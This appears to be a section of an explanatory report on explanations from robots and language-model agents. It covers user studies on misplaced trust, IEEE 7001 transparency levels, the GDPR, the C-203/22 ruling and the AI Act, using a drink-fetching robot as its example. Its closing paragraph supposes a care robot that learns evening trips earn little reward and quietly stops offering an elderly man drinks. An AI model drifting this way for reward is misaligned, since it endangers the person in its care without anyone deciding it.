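### Is more trust a good thing?

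Winikoff could treat higher trust as a success because his robot and drone acted correctly in every scenario. If an agent is wrong, an explanation that increases trust may do harm. Most of the recent evidence on this comes from studies of language models that answer questions, where researchers can easily control which answers are right.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions with two possible answers. For each question, participants saw a language model's answer, with or without an explanation and links to sources.

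| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. They also made people less curious. When a wrong answer came without an explanation, 65.3% of people wanted to ask a follow-up question, compared with 27.6% when it came with one. This is a problem for any agent that relies on users to ask about what they don't understand.

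Whether the extra trust is worthwhile depends on how often the agent is right and how much harm its mistakes do. In Kim and colleagues' figures, an explanation raised people's accuracy by 11.0 percentage points when the answer was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when the answer was wrong. If accepting a wrong answer is as harmful as rejecting a right one, explanations help overall as long as the system is right more than about 30% of the time. If it is ten times as harmful, the system has to be right more than about 81% of the time. These thresholds would differ for other tasks, and a persuasive explanation matters less when a robot is fetching drinks than when it is handing out medicine.

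The content of the explanation matters too. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, had people judge a model's answers to exam problems that were too hard for them to solve. Half the answers were wrong. The percentages below follow from the accuracy figures they report:

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
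|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Their figures support this less strongly than the researchers suggest, since acceptance rose far more for right answers than for wrong ones. Giving arguments both for and against an answer was the only kind of explanation that clearly lowered the share of wrong answers accepted in this sample. But with 25 people assigned to each group, the six-point difference from no explanation could easily be chance. The idea is still worth trying with agents. For example, an agent could say, "The refrigerator looked empty, but I couldn't see the bottom shelf,"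 which would give the user a reason to check.

People are poor at noticing what an explanation leaves out. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports that readers of flawed reasoning found omissions harder to detect than contradictions or invented facts, and that they tended to trust reasoning when they agreed with its conclusion. Experience helps only if people learn the outcomes. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who got no feedback were as likely to be persuaded by a model that had been wrong four times in a row as by one that had been right. The drink robot's user will soon find out if the drink is warm, but unless they open the refrigerator, they won't learn that there was a can inside all along.

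Explanations can help people judge when to trust an AI. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that, on questions from a law school admission test, a language model's explanations helped people accept its correct answers and overrule its mistakes. On another task, explanations made people more confident but no more accurate. The effect probably depends partly on whether people can check the reasoning themselves. In Kim and colleagues' study, people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. One such explanation included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent.

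An agent should give reasons its user can test. If it says "The refrigerator is empty," the user can open the door to see whether it is true, but the user has no similar way to check "The pantry has the highest expected reward."

### Small tasks, short exposure and online participants

Most of this evidence comes from paid participants who spent less than half an hour on a small online task. Median times were 14 minutes in Towers and colleagues' study, 15 in Kim and colleagues' and about 25 in Solomon and colleagues'. Winikoff's participants read about machines instead of watching them. Merker and colleagues used a real robot but had only 12 participants, and the typical demonstration lasted about 16 seconds. The earlier key-and-door experiment also used a small grid.

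The effects could be larger or smaller in a household. Someone who sees the robot make a hundred trips may learn its habits without any explanation, and may stop listening to repeated explanations. But they will have more chances to discover that an explanation was wrong. Gyevnar and Towers call for tests in more complex environments that resemble real use, and for standard benchmarks so researchers can compare results.

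Short online studies are also poorly suited to testing Sakai and Nagai's second requirement, a model of the user. Researchers usually give all participants the same briefing, but members of a household know different things. To test whether a robot can adapt to these differences, researchers would have to give people different information without telling the robot what each person was told, then check whether each person gets the explanation they need.

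## Do standards and laws require these explanations?

European law gives people a right to reasons for some automated decisions, such as the refusal of a loan, but seldom for what a robot does in a kitchen. The voluntary standard IEEE 7001 comes closer to what Sakai and Nagai have in mind. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body, published it on 4 March 2022, according to AI Standards Hub's *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems*, and it is free to read.

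### Five groups, five levels

In *IEEE P7001*, Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) describe the draft they helped to write. They define transparency as the transfer of information from a system or its designers to someone with a stake in the system. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of what the system did, and presented in a form and at a level of abstraction that are meaningful to the recipient. This definition covers three of Sakai and Nagai's four requirements: understandable terms, relevant information and suitable presentation. It adds honesty but omits the fourth requirement, a model of what the recipient already believes.

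The standard has separate scales for users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Each scale runs from 0 to 5. Winfield and colleagues' paper gives a shortened version for robots, while Schor, Norval and colleagues (2024), in *Mind The Gap*, quote a draft from the following month. These are the levels for users:

| Level | July 2021 paper, for robots | August 2021 draft, for all systems |
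|---|---|---|
| 0 | "None" | "barely or no transparency" |
| 1 | A user manual that "sets out how a robot will behave in different circumstances" | "accessible information including scenarios and general principles of operation" |
| 2 | The manual "presented as an interactive visualisation or simulation" | "interactive training material" |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | "a brief and immediate explanation of the system's most recent activity" |
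| 4 | A "what would you do if … ?" function | "a brief and immediate explanation of the system's activity in a given situation" |
| 5 | "Not defined" | "a continuous explanation of the behaviour, which adapts to the user's needs and context" |

The main difference is level 5. Schor and colleagues report no significant changes relevant to their work between the August draft and the published standard. IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* also lists five levels for every group, so the published version almost certainly defines the fifth level for users.

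The drink robot could meet the levels like this:

| Level | What the robot or its maker provides | Requirements involved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual that describes when the robot uses the refrigerator, the pantry and the shop | Understandable terms, presentation |
| 2 | A simulated kitchen where the user can empty the refrigerator and watch what the robot does | Presentation |
| 3 | "I went to the pantry because the refrigerator is empty." | Understandable terms, selection, presentation |
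| 4 | "If there were a can in the refrigerator, I would go there." | Understandable terms, presentation |
| 5 | A remark about the missing can to the user who was in the garden, and none to the brother who took it | All four |

Winfield and colleagues expect that almost every robot already comes with a manual, which is what level 1 requires. An accurate manual is harder to write for a robot that learned its behaviour, because nobody can describe accurately what a trained network will do in different circumstances without first extracting that information, for instance by fitting a decision tree. Level 2 avoids this problem because it requires a simulation, which can run the network itself. The levels for users aren't cumulative, so a maker may offer the simulation without the manual.

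Only level 5 calls for a user model. A robot that gives everyone the same answer can reach level 3, even if half of those people already knew about the refrigerator. "Continuous" can't sensibly mean commenting on every step, because adapting to the user's needs has to include sometimes staying quiet.

The levels for accident investigators are cumulative. Level 1 is a recording of the robot's surroundings. Level 2 adds a time-stamped log of sensor readings, commands and movements, and level 3 adds high-level decisions and a standard format. At level 4 the log must include the reasons for those decisions, and at level 5 the designers also supply tools for visualising it. Such a log would provide the memory that Langley and colleagues wanted. However, a model-free drink robot might have little to record as reasons beyond the values it assigned, 6.2 to the pantry and 4.6 to the refrigerator.

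### How much the standard demands

A system complies if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so a robot could pass with only a good manual. Winfield and colleagues consider it misleading to claim compliance without giving the levels, and want makers to state the level for each group. They recommend choosing the levels through an ethical risk assessment.

One of their worked examples is an imaginary hospital vacuum cleaner. It needs only levels 1 and 2 for users because it has few behaviours, which it can signal with lights and sounds. It needs level 3 for investigators but not level 4, partly because it doesn't learn. By the same reasoning, a robot that learns and chooses between a refrigerator, a pantry and a shop ought to have levels 3 and 4 for users and at least level 4 for investigators.

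An assessor checks whether a system demonstrably has the feature required at each level. They don't measure whether users can predict the robot any better. A robot that answered every question with "That was the best option" would have a "why" function of sorts, and the assessor would have to rely on the definition of transparency to fail it.

Schor and colleagues surveyed 40 designers about the levels and interviewed 22 of them. They showed each interviewee one of the first three levels and an example about either moderating videos or scoring loan applicants. Only four thought the level suited the example, and half thought it did under certain conditions. One pointed out that a malicious engineer with three or four true reasons for refusing a loan could comply fully with the standard and still give the most offensive one. The wording of the levels leaves the choice of reason to the designer.

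In the survey, 26 of the 32 people who rated level 5 called it difficult to provide. The sample was small, mostly European and drawn partly from the lead researcher's own contacts, and the interviews didn't deal with robots. The findings still suggest that publishing a standard will have little effect by itself, especially as 18 of the 22 interviewees used no standards when designing what users see.

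### The right to an explanation of a decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. If a system makes a decision about someone without human involvement, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them, Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Omeiza (2022), in *Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, stresses that Article 12 also requires this information to be intelligible. But for years it was unclear how much a company had to reveal.

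The EU Court of Justice settled much of this on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their personal data to reach that result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court suggested that telling the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result might be enough. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

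The suggestion about different data amounts to a counterfactual explanation, such as "With no missed payments last year, you would have got the contract." The words "actually applied" rule out a plausible reason that played no part in the decision. The judgment therefore requires faithfulness, selection and understandable terms, but it doesn't require the company to find out what the customer already believes.

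### The AI Act and its new dates

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. Three of its articles bear on explanation:

- **Article 13** requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for "deployers" to interpret their output and use it properly. Deployers are the organisations and professionals who use a system. The maker must also supply instructions that cover the system's capabilities and limitations.
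- **Article 14** requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The overseers must be able to interpret the output, override it and stop the system.
- **Article 86** gives a person the right to an explanation from the deployer of a decision based on the output of certain high-risk systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer has to explain the role the AI played and the main elements of the decision.

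Article 86 covers most of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, education and credit scoring. Unlike the GDPR, it also applies when a person makes the final decision with the AI's help.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Articles 13 and 14. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that is high-risk because it is part of a regulated product. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their makers significantly change the design, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

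Article 86 is in a different chapter, which still applies from its original date of 2 August 2026. But the article may have little effect before December 2027, because the rule that classifies the uses in Annex III as high-risk doesn't apply until then.

The delay is partly because the technical standards are late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management. Makers who follow these official standards are presumed to comply with the law. IEEE 7001 isn't one of them, so even a robot that reached its level 5 for every group would not get that presumption.

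### Which agents the rules reach

| Agent | Can the person affected demand an explanation? |
|---|---|
| A program that rejects loan applications by itself | Yes, under the GDPR |
| A program that scores job applicants for a manager | Yes under Article 86, once it takes effect, and possibly under the GDPR if the manager simply follows the score |
| A language model that books someone's holiday | Usually not |
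| The drink robot | No |

A legal duty to explain depends on whether the agent contributes to a decision with serious consequences for someone, regardless of how the agent learned. The robot's decision to go to the pantry has no such consequences. If the robot's maker stores video from the kitchen, the GDPR lets the brother ask for the footage of him taking the can, but it doesn't entitle the user to know why the robot walked past the refrigerator.

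Privacy may be a reason for an agent to say less. Winfield and colleagues note that a toy robot's explanations might reveal personal information about the child who owns it. Similarly, "Your brother drank it this morning" tells the user what the robot's camera saw another person do. In a shared house or a care home, "The refrigerator is empty" would be a better answer.

Articles 13 and 14 also don't apply to the drink robot in most cases. Fetching drinks isn't listed in Annex III, and a private person who uses a robot at home isn't a deployer. The robot's AI could still count as high-risk if it were a safety component of a product that needs outside certification. But the 2026 amendment excludes AI used solely for purposes such as convenience or user assistance, unless its failure would endanger people. If a robot used one program to choose where to find a drink and another to avoid collisions,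 the first would therefore fall outside the rules. A single network that did both would be harder to exclude, because the same weights that choose where to look would also control collision avoidance.

The amendment also took machinery out of the AI Act's main regime. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes this as moving the protection rather than dropping it, because the European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028.

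That regulation, due to apply from January 2027, already contains the requirement in European law that is closest to Sakai and Nagai's idea of an explainable robot. Where relevant, its section on ergonomics requires machines with evolving behaviour and some autonomy to tell their operators what they are going to do and why, in a way the operators can understand. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* points out that the existing safety requirements stay in force while the Commission drafts the new ones. The regulation excludes many household appliances, which come under other product laws, so it is more likely to cover a drink robot in a hotel than one in a family kitchen.

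### Reasons for a decision and reasons for a step

A right to reasons lets someone challenge a decision after it has affected them. The person asks the company, which under the GDPR normally has a month to reply. An employee may write the answer, so the agent itself doesn't have to explain anything, provided the company can establish what the agent did. The drink robot's user, however, wants to know what is happening now, in time to wait, object or get out of the way, so even an accurate answer would be useless a month later.

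The two kinds of explanation also differ in content. A rejected borrower needs to know which facts about them affected the decision and what would have changed it, while the robot's user needs to know whichever fact about the kitchen they are missing. An agent could therefore satisfy the court's test in C-203/22 and still leave its user confused.

A legal duty to explain every step would be excessive for an agent that fetches drinks, and explanations can make people more willing to accept mistakes. The gap matters more when small steps add up. Suppose a care robot learns that evening trips earn it little reward, and gradually stops offering an elderly man drinks after six o'clock. Nobody decided this, and no single evening's choice looks like a decision with legal effects, yet over several weeks he could become dehydrated. His daughter would struggle to identify a decision to challenge under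 the GDPR or Article 86. With a level 4 robot, she could ask what it would do if her father had drunk nothing since lunch.
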